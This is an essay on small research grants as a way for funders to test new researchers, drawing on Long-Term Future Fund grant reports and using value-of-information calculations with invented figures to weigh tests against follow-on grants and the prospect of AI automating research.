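# Small research grants as talent scouting and information gathering

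## What it means to use a grant as a test

A research grant pays for a piece of work. When it goes to someone with little research experience, it also produces evidence about the person and the idea. Six months or a year later there is a paper, a rough draft, or very little, and the funder knows more than it could have learned from the application. That knowledge can be worth money, because the funder often has to decide whether to give the same person a larger sum or back other people with similar plans.

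The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report includes one grant of this kind, $30,000 to Tegan McCaslin for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. The fund gave charitable money to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future. Much of it went to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Most of the fund's awards were small grants, which are early awards, usually between a few hundred dollars and about $150,000, to people or projects without much of a track record, meaning past work that a funder can inspect.

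McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and was looking for a job. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, gave two reasons for it. The first was that McCaslin had spent several years among people working on existential risk, and helping someone who has already earned trust find a better position takes fewer resources than bringing in an outsider, who would need years to earn it. The second was that researchers between jobs need enough money to explore their options without worrying about rent. Habryka had read a little of McCaslin's research and thought it looked promising, but he wrote that this was not why he recommended the grant. If she asked for more money in six months to focus on solo research, he would want to spend much more time reading her work and talking with her.

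McCaslin did ask for more money, and eight months after the first payout Habryka (2019) recommended another $40,000. By then she had worked with researchers he trusted, the fund had received good testimonials, and she had sent in early drafts, including one comparing biological evolution with deep learning. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report records a third award, of $80,401. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, supported it primarily because of what the first two grants had produced. He had read McCaslin's report on primate and bird brains and skimmed a later draft of the evolution paper. He thought the questions were ambitious and the methods mostly reasonable, but complained that both projects relied on very few data points.

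The second and third awards are follow-on funding, later and usually larger money that a funder gives or refuses partly because of what the first grant showed. Neither of Habryka's two reasons in 2019 was to find out how good McCaslin was, but the grant still worked as a test because Habryka made the next decision depend on its results. Here, a grant counts as a test whenever its result could change what somebody does next.

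### The project, the person and the idea

The first thing a small grant buys is the project, which in McCaslin's case was research that other people could read and use. The project return is the value of such work, excluding anything the funder learns about the researcher.

The funder also learns whether the person picks good questions, finishes things, and can work without a boss. Fund managers sometimes care about this more than about the project. In the same round as McCaslin's first grant, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on "impact measures", which are rules for limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka thought that line of research was very unlikely to solve the central problems, but he liked that Turner read mathematics textbooks and reviewed them in public, started on real problems early, and asked for feedback.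 He asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of that process and not of the research direction. But he added that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one so large, if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about Turner's work.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund in 2021, considered a request from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for money for a very new team. Bergal judged the team's members as if they were independent researchers, and found them new and promising enough to be worth paying for a year "to see what they produce".

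A grant can also provide information about an idea. In the same round Eth recommended $135,000 for the Legal Priorities Project, a young organisation doing academic legal research on the long-term future. He was not convinced by its plan to influence policymakers through scholarship. But nobody had tried much in that area, and he argued that the organisation's progress, or lack of it, would be informative about the whole area as well as about the organisation. What a funder learns about legal research as a way of influencing policy helps it assess every later applicant who proposes the same thing, whereas what it learns about McCaslin helps with decisions about McCaslin.

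A grant yields one result, which depends on both the person and the idea, so a disappointing project may mean a weak researcher, a dead end, or bad luck. A funder can sometimes tell which by looking at how the person worked. Ozzie Gooen had built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution, but it never attracted enough users. Habryka thought the tool was well made and innovative, and he treated the low user numbers more as evidence that it is hard to get people to use such products than as evidence against Gooen. In 2019 the fund gave Gooen $70,000 to build another forecasting tool, after an earlier grant of $20,000. Habryka may have been right, but somebody who liked Gooen could easily reach the same conclusion, and a funder who excuses every failure this way is no longer testing people.

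A funder that uses a grant as a test starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to a claim such as "this applicant is a strong researcher" before making the grant. The signal is the observable result of the grant, which the funder treats as evidence about the applicant's ability. The posterior is the probability the funder gives to the claim after seeing the signal.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that an applicant is strong. Strong researchers produce a promising draft within the grant period 80% of the time, and other applicants do so 40% of the time. The chance that the applicant is strong and produces a promising draft is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the chance that the applicant is not strong but produces one is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If a promising draft arrives, the funder's estimate that the applicant is strong rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%. If none arrives, it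 falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%.

The draft is useful as a test only if the funder would act differently at a 40% chance that the person is strong than at a 10% chance. If the funder gives larger grants only to people with at least a one in three chance of being strong, the draft determines whether this person gets one. If it would renew anyone above 5%, it renews in both cases, and the draft doesn't affect its decision, however good the research is.

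### Three ways a grant can come before a good career

Many people who receive small grants go on to do well, but this doesn't prove that the grants helped funders find them. Their success has at least three explanations, and only one involves information.

The grant may have funded work that revealed ability the researcher already had but nobody could see. Bergal was hoping for this from the Rethink Priorities hires.

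The grant may also have improved the researcher by providing time, practice and teaching. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study before starting a doctorate. The plan was to work through textbooks, write well-known learning algorithms from scratch and join a reading group on AI safety. Habryka felt less confident about this than about any other grant he recommended in that round, and he was comfortable with less checking partly because the sum was the smallest. His main argument, that time for self-study can matter a great deal to people entering the field, holds even if nobody reviews Lummis's work afterwards.

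Fellowships mix the two. A fellowship is a fixed period of paid research, often with a mentor, after which others can judge the fellow's work. Anthropic (2026), an AI company, has taken its fellows programme for new researchers and adapted it into a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. Residents get a mentor, time for self-study and a placement of between six weeks and six months. These are people with long track records, but in other fields, so there is still something to find out. At the end both the resident and the company should have a better idea of whether the move makes sense, and the resident should also have become better at the work. (Some programmes use the word more loosely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* pays no living stipend. It gives doctoral students $7,000 a year for conferences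 and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and they can apply each year to extend it.)

The remaining possibility is that the grant served as a credential, which influences employers and other funders regardless of the work's quality. In the 2021 report, Adam Gleave, another manager at the fund, argued for funding doctorates because the programmes generally teach research skills well and the degree is a valuable credential. He also noted that a student's record during a doctorate strongly affects later job offers, and that this effect is hard to overcome.

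A grant can improve a researcher, give them a credential, or reveal their ability. One way to separate these is to imagine that nobody ever sees the results of the grant. The researcher would still have the skills they gained, so a grant meant to improve them would keep almost all of its value. The credential would also still work, because people are persuaded by the line on the CV. But a grant meant to reveal ability would fail, because nobody would learn anything from it. Only revealing ability therefore counts as information, and a funder should not add the benefits of training or prestige to the value of what it learns. Those benefits may be excellent reasons for a grant, but they call for different evidence.

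In real cases, information and credentials are rarely so easy to separate. Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, gives two examples in *Why self fund your regranting*. Three grantmakers published their reasons for giving to Timaeus, then a very young AI safety research group, and those published reasons helped when Timaeus applied to larger funders. The larger funders may have learned something true about the group from the reasons, or they may only have noticed who had given, in which case the grants served as a credential. Either way, an outsider would see a small grant followed by a bigger one. In the other example, a survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech started with $8,000. Someone mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder, paid for the rest. The follow-on money seems to have come because the project got noticed, before there was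 a finished result to judge.

McCaslin's grants did several things at once. The first was meant to give her breathing space. By 2021 she had also had two years of practice, so some of what Eth admired may have been skill that she did not have in 2019. This hardly mattered for his decision, because he needed to know how good her work was at that point, but it matters a great deal for judging what the first $30,000 achieved.

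### Who makes these grants, and the question they raise

The Long-Term Future Fund made grants like these from 2017 until its managers decided to close it in August 2026. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, some of the managers plan to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Habryka where several donors share a pool of evaluators. The Transformative AI Fund, which has taken over much of the old fund's territory, expects its grants to typically be below $150,000. AI companies also make small awards, though not always in cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's platform for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

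Some of the money goes through regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals a budget and lets each of them make grants alone. Manifund credits the FTX Future Fund with pioneering the approach, and has run several rounds of its own. In 2025 Manifund compared choosing grantees to hiring and to investing in start-ups, and advised, "Fund people, not projects". Regranting also tests the regrantors, since the donor can see how their grants turn out. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recommends doing this deliberately, by finding talented people, giving them a budget, and raising it if they make good grants.

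Few funders say in writing that they make grants to learn something, but the AI Risk Mitigation Fund does. Its *Our grantmaking process* lists information value as a separate consideration, alongside track record, a clear account of how the work would reduce risk, and willingness to back long shots. The fund explains that some grants explore new areas and so inform later decisions, both its own and other grantmakers'. Its example is Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The fund's team, then working at the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to pay for his videos, when other funders doubted that technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts was worth much. The team wanted the videos and also wanted to learn whether the approach could work. It now counts the grant among its better ones and has kept funding Miles.

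This principle is clear enough, but both its wording and the example are about testing ideas, in the form of areas and approaches, and leave out learning about an untried person. The example is also a grant that turned out well, so the project's return alone might have justified it. A grant that failed and saved the fund from a much larger mistake would be a better example.

The Transformative AI Fund makes a different case for small grants. It expects most of them to return little or nothing, and the occasional great success to make up for the rest. That argument could hold even if funders learned nothing from the results, because the great successes are themselves project returns. A grant is harder to justify when the project is worth less than it costs. Suppose a project costs $30,000 and the funder values it at $20,000, counting everything the work itself might lead to. Judged only as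 a project, it should not be funded. If the result would also help the funder decide whether to commit several hundred thousand dollars to the same researcher, the grant is justified when that information is worth at least $10,000, which it may or may not be.

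## How to calculate what a test of a researcher is worth

A funder can estimate the value of what it would learn from a small grant if it is willing to guess a few quantities. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the method in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory". He wanted to measure the value of information in money. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures only how much a message reduces someone's uncertainty, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information whether a lunch or a company depends on it.

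Howard explained the value of information with the example of a construction firm bidding for a contract. The lowest bid wins, and the firm knows neither its rivals' lowest bid nor exactly what the job would cost. To find how much the firm should pay to learn the rival bid in advance, Howard first calculated the profit it could expect if it bid as well as possible on what it already knew. He then calculated the profit it could expect if it learned the rival bid first. In that case, it would bid just under a high rival bid and stay out if the rival bid was below its own costs. The firm can't know beforehand which bid it will discover, so he averaged over all the possibilities. The difference between the two expected profits is the value of the information, which is the most the firm should pay for it.

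The method suits any setting where trials are expensive and the first choices must rest on very little data. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) recommends a version of it to laboratory scientists. One of its examples is a search for a cancer drug among perhaps 100,000 candidate molecules, with enough money to test 40 or 50. Funders of new researchers also have many candidates, few trials and a prior based mostly on judgement.

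### The formula for a grant followed by one larger decision

Suppose a funder can make a small grant now and a larger one to the same person later. Let X2 be the dollar value of the work that the larger grant would produce, c2 its cost, and s the signal from the small grant. E stands for an expected value, which is an average weighted by probability, and E[X2|s] is the expected value of the follow-on work once the funder has seen the signal. The information from the small grant is then worth

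**E[max(0, E[X2|s] − c2)] − max(0, E[X2] − c2)**

The term after the minus sign is what the funder expects to gain if it decides today, without a test. If it expects the follow-on work to be worth more than it costs, it makes the larger grant and gains the difference. Otherwise it keeps its money and gains nothing, which is why the term is written as "max(0, …)".

The part before the minus sign is the expected gain for a funder that waits for the signal. For each result the small grant might produce, the funder revises its estimate, decides whether to make the larger grant, and works out the gain. It then averages these gains, weighting each by how likely that result is.

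The small grant is worth making if this figure and the project return together exceed its cost.

The funder has to supply every number, and some are hard to estimate. For example, nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on an AI safety paper. For a funder with a limited budget, the cost c2 is the value it gives up elsewhere by making the follow-on grant. If its next best use of $200,000 would produce $300,000 of value, c2 is $300,000.

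### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. A strong researcher turns a $200,000 follow-on grant into work worth $1,000,000, and an ordinary one turns it into work worth $100,000. The funder therefore gains $800,000 by backing a strong researcher and loses $100,000 by backing an ordinary one. The funder can't tell from an application whether a researcher is strong, but it believes that 10% of applicants are.

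Without a test, the follow-on work has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $100,000 = $190,000. This is $10,000 less than the work costs, so the funder refuses everybody and gains nothing.

Now suppose the funder offers a test, a small grant of $20,000 for a project worth $10,000. Strong researchers pass 70% of the time, and ordinary ones pass 10% of the time. Out of 100 applicants, 7 strong researchers and 9 ordinary ones pass. Someone who passes therefore has a 7 in 16 (about 44%) chance of being strong, and the expected value of their follow-on work is $493,750. The funder makes the larger grant and expects to gain $293,750.

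Of the 84 who fail, only 3 are strong. Follow-on work by someone in this group has an expected value of about $132,000, so the funder refuses them, as it would have without the test.

An applicant has a 16% chance of passing, so the expected gain from testing one is 0.16 × $293,750 = $47,000. The funder would have gained nothing without the test, so the value of the information is $47,000. Adding the project's $10,000 value and subtracting the $20,000 cost leaves a net gain of $37,000 per applicant tested. A funder that counted only the project would see a loss of $10,000 and turn the grant down.

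The test's value depends heavily on how common strong researchers are. The table repeats the calculation for two other shares of strong researchers, keeping everything else the same. Its last column gives the value of a test that never makes a mistake.

| Share of applicants who are strong | Chance of being strong after a pass | Chance of being strong after a fail | Value of the information | Net gain from the test | Value of perfect information |
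|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 0.7% | $1,400 | −$8,600 | $16,000 |
| 10% | 44% | 3.6% | $47,000 | $37,000 | $80,000 |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% | $0 | −$10,000 | $70,000 |

The follow-on grant breaks even when the applicant has a one in nine chance, or about 11%, of being strong. When only 2% of applicants are strong, passing the test raises that chance to 12.5%, just above break-even. Most people who pass are still ordinary, so the funder makes the follow-on grant but expects to gain little. The information from the test is worth $1,400, less than the $10,000 that the test loses as a project.

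When 30% of applicants are strong, the funder would make the follow-on grant without any test, expecting to gain $170,000. Failing the test cuts the chance that an applicant is strong from 30% to 12.5%. That is a large drop, but 12.5% is still high enough to justify the grant, so the funder would make it after either result. The information is therefore worth nothing, and the funder would do better to make the follow-on grant immediately.

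As before, information has value only where it can change a decision. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, add that its value can never be negative, since somebody who learns something useless can always do what they would have done before. (The test can still lose money, because the funder has to pay for it.)

In the invented example, the result can change the decision only if between about 1.8% and 27% of applicants are strong, and the test covers its cost only if between about 3.5% and 24% are. The information is worth most, about $53,000, when one applicant in nine is strong, which is the point where the funder is exactly undecided about the follow-on grant. So a funder that is already confident about an applicant, in either direction, usually has little reason to pay for a test unless the test is reliable enough to overturn that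 confidence.

### What perfect information would add

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could tell the firm the rival bid. If 10% of applicants are strong, a clairvoyant who could identify them would be worth $80,000 per applicant, because the funder would back only them and gain $800,000 from each. The small grant provides $47,000 of that value. Of the remaining $33,000, $24,000 is lost because some strong researchers fail the test and $9,000 because some ordinary ones pass.

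This split shows which improvements to the test would be worth most. If strong researchers passed 80% of the time instead of 70%, the information would be worth another $8,000 per applicant. Halving the share of ordinary researchers who pass, from 10% to 5%, would add only $4,500. In this example, missing a good person costs eight times as much as funding a mediocre one, so the funder should tolerate quite a few false alarms. If follow-on grants to ordinary researchers did real harm, or took up scarce supervisor time, avoiding false alarms could matter more than avoiding misses.

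No real test can be worth more than perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) describes the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what anybody should spend on a survey or other investigation. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville recommends calculating this limit first, because it is much easier to work out than the value of an imperfect test and immediately rules out some tests as too expensive.

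For example, suppose 2% of applicants are strong and somebody proposes a $60,000 grant for a project worth $30,000. The grant loses $30,000 as a project, and even perfect information would be worth only $16,000, so the funder can reject it without asking how reliable the test is. The $20,000 test loses only $10,000 as a project, which is less than $16,000, so it passes this check. The funder has to do the full calculation to find that it isn't worth funding either.

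When 30% of researchers are strong, the small grant's information is worth nothing, but perfect information is worth $70,000 per researcher. Without it, the funder would back the 70 ordinary researchers in every 100 and lose $100,000 on each. A bigger or better test might therefore be worth paying for.

### What else moves the figure

A test is useful only if researchers' follow-on work differs in value, and larger differences make it more valuable. If 10% of applicants are still strong, but strong researchers use the follow-on grant to produce work worth $1,450,000 and ordinary ones produce work worth $50,000, the average is still $190,000. The same test then provides information worth $74,000 instead of $47,000. If the values are $550,000 and $150,000, the average is again $190,000, but the information is worth $20,000.

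A test can become less valuable to a funder when the best researchers produce more. If strong researchers produce $2,000,000 while ordinary ones still produce $100,000, the information is now worth only $27,000, because the average applicant has become worth funding untested and the test helps only by stopping some grants to people who fail. Hilton reached a general version of this result in a paper on what determines information value. Some features of an information source change its value in a consistent direction, but features of the decision and of the person making it do not. Funders therefore can't rely on a rule such as "test more when the stakes are higher" and have to check whether the higher stakes have already settled the decision.

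The value of the information grows in proportion to the follow-on budget, as long as returns keep pace with spending. If the funder could give $600,000 and get three times as much from each type of researcher, the information would be worth $141,000, while the test would still cost $20,000. With a follow-on grant of only $50,000 and returns a quarter as large, the information would be worth $11,750, slightly more than the test's $10,000 loss. If nobody has follow-on money to give, the information is worth nothing unless it guides some other decision, such as a job offer.

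*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. That alone would be a reason to test many more people now, but the post also explains that most of this money is waiting for a very small number of advisers who can find and check opportunities. A test result can't change a decision if no adviser has time to read it, so advisers' time limits the value of testing as much as money does.

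The same evidence can also inform several decisions. If another organisation were deciding whether to hire the same researcher for a different project, with the same stakes and starting beliefs, the result would be worth $47,000 to each organisation, or $94,000 in total. The values can be added only when the decisions are separate. Two funders considering the same follow-on project can't both count the gain from it, because the project will happen only once.

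MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found employers who wanted evidence they could reuse. Interviewees placed little weight on ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant", as one put it, but a great deal on the judgement of AI safety researchers they knew. Its report suggests that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste (the ability to choose questions worth working on), speed, communication and independence. Each evaluation would cost little once the fellowship had taken place, and several employers could use it.

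Evidence about an idea, as in the case of the Legal Priorities Project, can inform decisions about many later applicants. Similarly, in an example from Reyes and Powell, trying one diabetes drug on a patient also provides information about related drugs. The funder should add up the first grant's effect on all its decisions about later applicants, though the grant will matter less by the tenth decision because the funder will know more by then.

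Evidence about a person goes out of date too. Once a researcher has spent two years on a follow-on grant, funders can learn far more from that record than from the original six-month project. Researchers also improve, lose interest, or take jobs where the funder's opinion no longer matters. A funder should count only the decisions it will make while the small grant is still some of the best evidence it has.

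### Whether fast AI progress makes the test pointless

Knowing who is a good researcher is useful only while human researchers still make a difference. If AI systems will soon do the research themselves, a funder that spends 2027 finding talented people may have no use for what it learns.

*Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical...* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about training. It assumes that somebody can build an AI that does alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) safely, and well enough to make human efforts obsolete. If such a system were coming tomorrow, running this summer's MATS fellowship would have little point. The post concludes that "sufficiently short timelines devalue the training of new human researchers", but allows that people might work alongside the machines for weeks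 to years. The argument applies equally to testing, because knowing who is skilled is useful to a funder only for as long as skilled researchers are.

In 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) took a similar view. Asya Bergal, who had moved from the Long-Term Future Fund to Coefficient Giving, argued there for more programmes that bring people into the field. The commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety over the following year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems, and said they would already have given less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

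In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and used the scores to improve it. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods beat the humans' methods, and giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

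Eight hours is a short time for a person to do research, and the problems were ones that public benchmarks could already score. Even so, many small grants pay newcomers for exactly this sort of work, where somebody else has defined the problem and progress is easy to measure. (Chen and colleagues did the study in Anthropic's fellows programme, so a scheme for trying out human researchers was still producing useful results in 2026.)

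Forecasts from inside the AI companies are more drastic. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (quoted in Lermen 2026). According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 which claimed, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating this work.

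Suppose the six-month test in the invented example starts in January 2027, and the follow-on grant would run for two years from July 2027. Assume that the follow-on work builds up value evenly over the two years and, pessimistically, that human research becomes worthless on the day full automation arrives. If automation has a 60% chance of arriving at the end of 2028 and otherwise arrives after the grant ends, the follow-on work has 85% of its original expected value, and the information is worth about $35,000 instead of $47,000. If automation has the same chance of arriving at the start of 2028 instead, the information is worth about $11,500, only just enough to justify the test. The value of the information falls faster than the value of the work because the follow-on grant still costs $200,000.

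The funder loses much less if automation arrives before it has committed the larger sum. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human research will be worthless by July 2027. If that happens, the funder will see it and keep its $200,000, so the information is worth half of $47,000, or $23,500, which is still more than the test costs. The test would stop paying for itself only if the chance of automation during those six months were nearly 80%. A funder can get some of the same protection later by paying the follow-on grant in instalments and stopping if the work is no longer useful.

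Several writers reply that AI progress will make some human researchers more valuable. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts alignment research by how easily AI can take it over. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all clearly specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect that within 18 months it would take over the judgement needed to turn a vague worry into a precise question or to choose a research direction. He argues that as experiments get cheaper to run, people with good judgement can get much more done, and that funders should invest heavily in them.

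In interviews by MATS Research, organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with taste and strategic judgement. Joe Carlsmith offers a reason for the difference in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). People have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, so they should be able to check an AI's empirical work. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, so it is harder to hand over safely. But he also thinks automated empirical researchers could help a great deal with automating the rest of alignment research.

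In the formula's terms, these writers expect a wider spread of ability. Suppose AI raises the value of a strong researcher's follow-on work to $1,500,000 and makes an ordinary researcher's work worthless. If 10% of applicants are still strong, the information is worth $73,000, more than before. If the bar has also risen so that only 5% are strong, it is worth $26,500. So even if the reply is right about the value of good judgement, a funder may have less reason to test newcomers if few of them have it.

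Africa's forecast is also a weak basis for long plans. He calls the quantitative evidence about turning worries into precise questions "thin", and his view of strategic judgement rests mostly on nobody having claimed to automate it. The 18 months in his forecast end in September 2027. The recipient of a six-month grant made at the end of 2026 would report only a few months before then, and most of a two-year follow-on grant would fall afterwards.

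Another reply, from *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), is that even a very incomplete research programme could be handed to capable AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to pursue. If that is right, the example is too harsh in assuming that follow-on work becomes worthless when automation arrives. How much value survives depends on how much those systems gain from human starting points. Chen and colleagues found no gain, but they studied problems where the goal was already clear, whereas the post is mainly about choosing which questions to pursue.

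The most helpful reply for funders came from a commenter on Bergal's post, who answered a question about AI timelines by saying that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year, and that the concern about timelines applies mainly to programmes for much younger people. Bergal's post gives the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who began AI safety research on the side in 2022 with a Long-Term Future Fund grant, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for signs of deception. Bergal warns that she partly cherry-picked her examples, so Hobbhahn's case shows only that people can progress this quickly.

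On balance, the time-horizon argument justifies giving up slow tests, but not testing altogether. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a large funder can prepare for more than one date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the organisation's other AI teams hedge across different timelines. A grant to a teenager who might do good research in 2032 now needs a justification other than the information it provides. A six-month grant to somebody who could lead a project next summer can still provide enough information to justify its cost, as long as it tests judgement and not just the ability to run experiments that an AI could run.

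A few of the organisations that MATS Research interviewed suggested going faster still, with four-week work trials. These would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. The project return would be close to zero, so the employer would be paying almost entirely for information about whom to hire.

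## Why models of project returns leave this value out

Funders who back many risky projects often use a return-distribution model, which treats each grant's project return as a draw from the same distribution, unaffected by earlier draws. In this model, a portfolio is worth the sum of its draws, so the funder should make as many grants as it can afford if the average draw is worth more than a grant costs, and none if it is worth less.

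Project returns usually have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large outcomes supply much of the total. For example, Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value of the companies it has backed. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* applies the same thinking to charity. It rates a $1 million grant that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, and otherwise achieves nothing, as equally promising as one that would certainly prevent 500.

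The Transformative AI Fund's case for small grants is that rare great successes make up for the rest. The fund expects payoffs to follow a power law, a kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose that one $25,000 grant in fifty leads to work worth $2 million and the others produce nothing. The average grant is then worth $40,000, which is more than it costs, so the fund should make such grants. Its seed money of about $1 million would pay for 40 of them, with a 45% chance that none would be a great success. A larger budget would make the total return more predictable, but the argument still wouldn't depend on the fund learning from the results.

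The fund comes closer to describing the value of a test when it argues that large grants go to established organisations, which exist only because somebody once gave them a small grant. It writes that whether a pilot project runs often depends on a first $25,000. This is a good reason to count later grants when valuing early ones. However, the argument is about how many organisations there are to fund, and it could hold even if later funders chose among them at random, whereas a test is valuable because it helps those funders choose better.

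Grantmakers seldom write down a distribution of possible returns when they assess an application. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how managers at the Long-Term Future Fund worked in 2023. Each application had one manager, who investigated it and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time and had earlier varied between 2.0 and 2.5. A manager explained in the comments that a score of zero was supposed to mean a grant no better than burning the money. The managers mainly tried to judge how likely a grant was to belong above the threshold and did not explicitly track cost-effectiveness, so a grant scored 4 was not necessarily worth twice as much as one scored 2.

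To show donors what extra money would buy, the fund ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs from the top down. Like the return-distribution model, this values each application separately. A manager could still give a higher score to a grant the fund would learn a lot from. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, wrote that signs of a promising "early-career investment" would help a recent graduate's application if the proposal was otherwise unexciting. But a single score of 2.6 doesn't show how much is for the project and how much is for what the fund would learn.

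The post illustrates its thresholds with fictional applicants based on real ones. One is a computer science graduate with a doctorate who had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, "without substantial results", and now wanted $85,000 to move into a more theoretical area. The fund would have approved this request only if it had raised about $7.5 million in six months, above its target of $5 million. If the results of the first grant helped the managers rank the new request low, that grant was useful as a test, even though it would appear only as a failure in a list of project returns.

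### What a sum of separate draws omits

Two grants to the same person are not independent draws, because the person brings the same abilities to both. Funders know this. Coefficient Giving writes, on the page that explains its hits-based approach, that past performance predicts future results, and that it "doubled down" on housing reform when the early activists turned out to be credible and influential. It would have had no reason to do so if the draws were independent. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it called grants that provide information "giving to learn". It discussed these separately from hits-based giving, and had in mind learning what opportunities a cause offers rather than how good a particular researcher is.

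A funder can also stop after the first result. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin showed how much difference this makes to whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They complained that people treated the question as all or nothing, when the government could pay for one stage and then decide about the next.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Suppose the first stage of a project costs $1 million, the second costs $9 million, and the finished project has an expected value of $8 million. If the government has to commit to both stages now, it expects to lose $2 million. Now suppose the first stage will show, with equal odds, that the finished project is worth either $14 million or $2 million. If it is worth $2 million, the government stops, having lost $1 million. If it is worth $14 million, the government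 spends the other $9 million and comes out $4 million ahead. On average, the government gains $1.5 million from a project it should have rejected if it had to commit to both stages at the start.

In the paper's base case, the full subsidy programme would cost $10 billion and was worth starting as long as the expected cost of fuel from coal was less than $11 a barrel above the price of imported oil. Starting could be worthwhile even if the government expected to lose money on every barrel, because it could cancel the programme if costs stayed high.

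Companies face the same problem when they value investments. *Brealey, Myers, and Allen on Real Options* (2008) observes that managers often cite "strategic" value to justify a project that loses money by the standard calculation. Such a project often gives the company the option to make a profitable follow-on investment, which the standard calculation generally misses. The paper still starts with the standard calculation, then adds the value of the option. A funder can likewise estimate the project return first and then add the value of the information.

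Other funders can use the result too, but a sum of one funder's project returns leaves out their gains. Weitzman and colleagues thought this was the one convincing argument for a subsidy, since the first company to build a large plant would show the whole industry what it cost but receive only a fraction of the industry's profits. The Long-Term Future Fund is now an extreme case. When it decided to close, it passed almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. Grantees who finish their projects after the closure will have to show the results to somebody else, so any value in those last tests will come from other funders' decisions.

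### Why a heavier tail does not fill the gap

A funder can't reliably account for this value by assuming that the rare successes are bigger, because luck and ability can produce the same distribution of first results.

In the previous section's invented example, 10% of applicants are strong and 16% pass the $20,000 test. A second group could have the same pass rate if everyone in it were equally able and each person had a 16% chance of passing by luck. If a project that passes is worth $62,500 and one that fails is worth nothing, the average project is worth $10,000 in both cases, and a funder looking at a chart of project returns could not tell the groups apart.

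The funder should still treat people who pass in the first group differently from those who pass in the second. In the first group, a pass raises the expected value of the follow-on work to $493,750, so the funder should pay the $200,000 it costs. In the second group, the funder learns nothing about the person from a pass, so the expected value stays at $190,000 and the funder should refuse to pay for the work.

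A heavier tail doesn't change this. If one project in a hundred is worth $1 million and the rest are worth nothing, the average is still $10,000. If larger successes raise the average above $20,000, the small grants are worth making for the projects alone, but the funder still doesn't know whether to back the winners again.

Learning can also be valuable when there is no heavy tail. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived a rule for when to continue a project that the funder can review at any time. They assumed that the final benefit follows a normal distribution, in which extreme outcomes are very rare. Even so, it can be right to continue a project whose expected benefit is negative before subtracting any remaining costs. This requires the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of its uncertainty, to exceed about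 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. The funder would stop a harmful project before completing it, so it keeps the good outcomes and avoids most of the bad ones.

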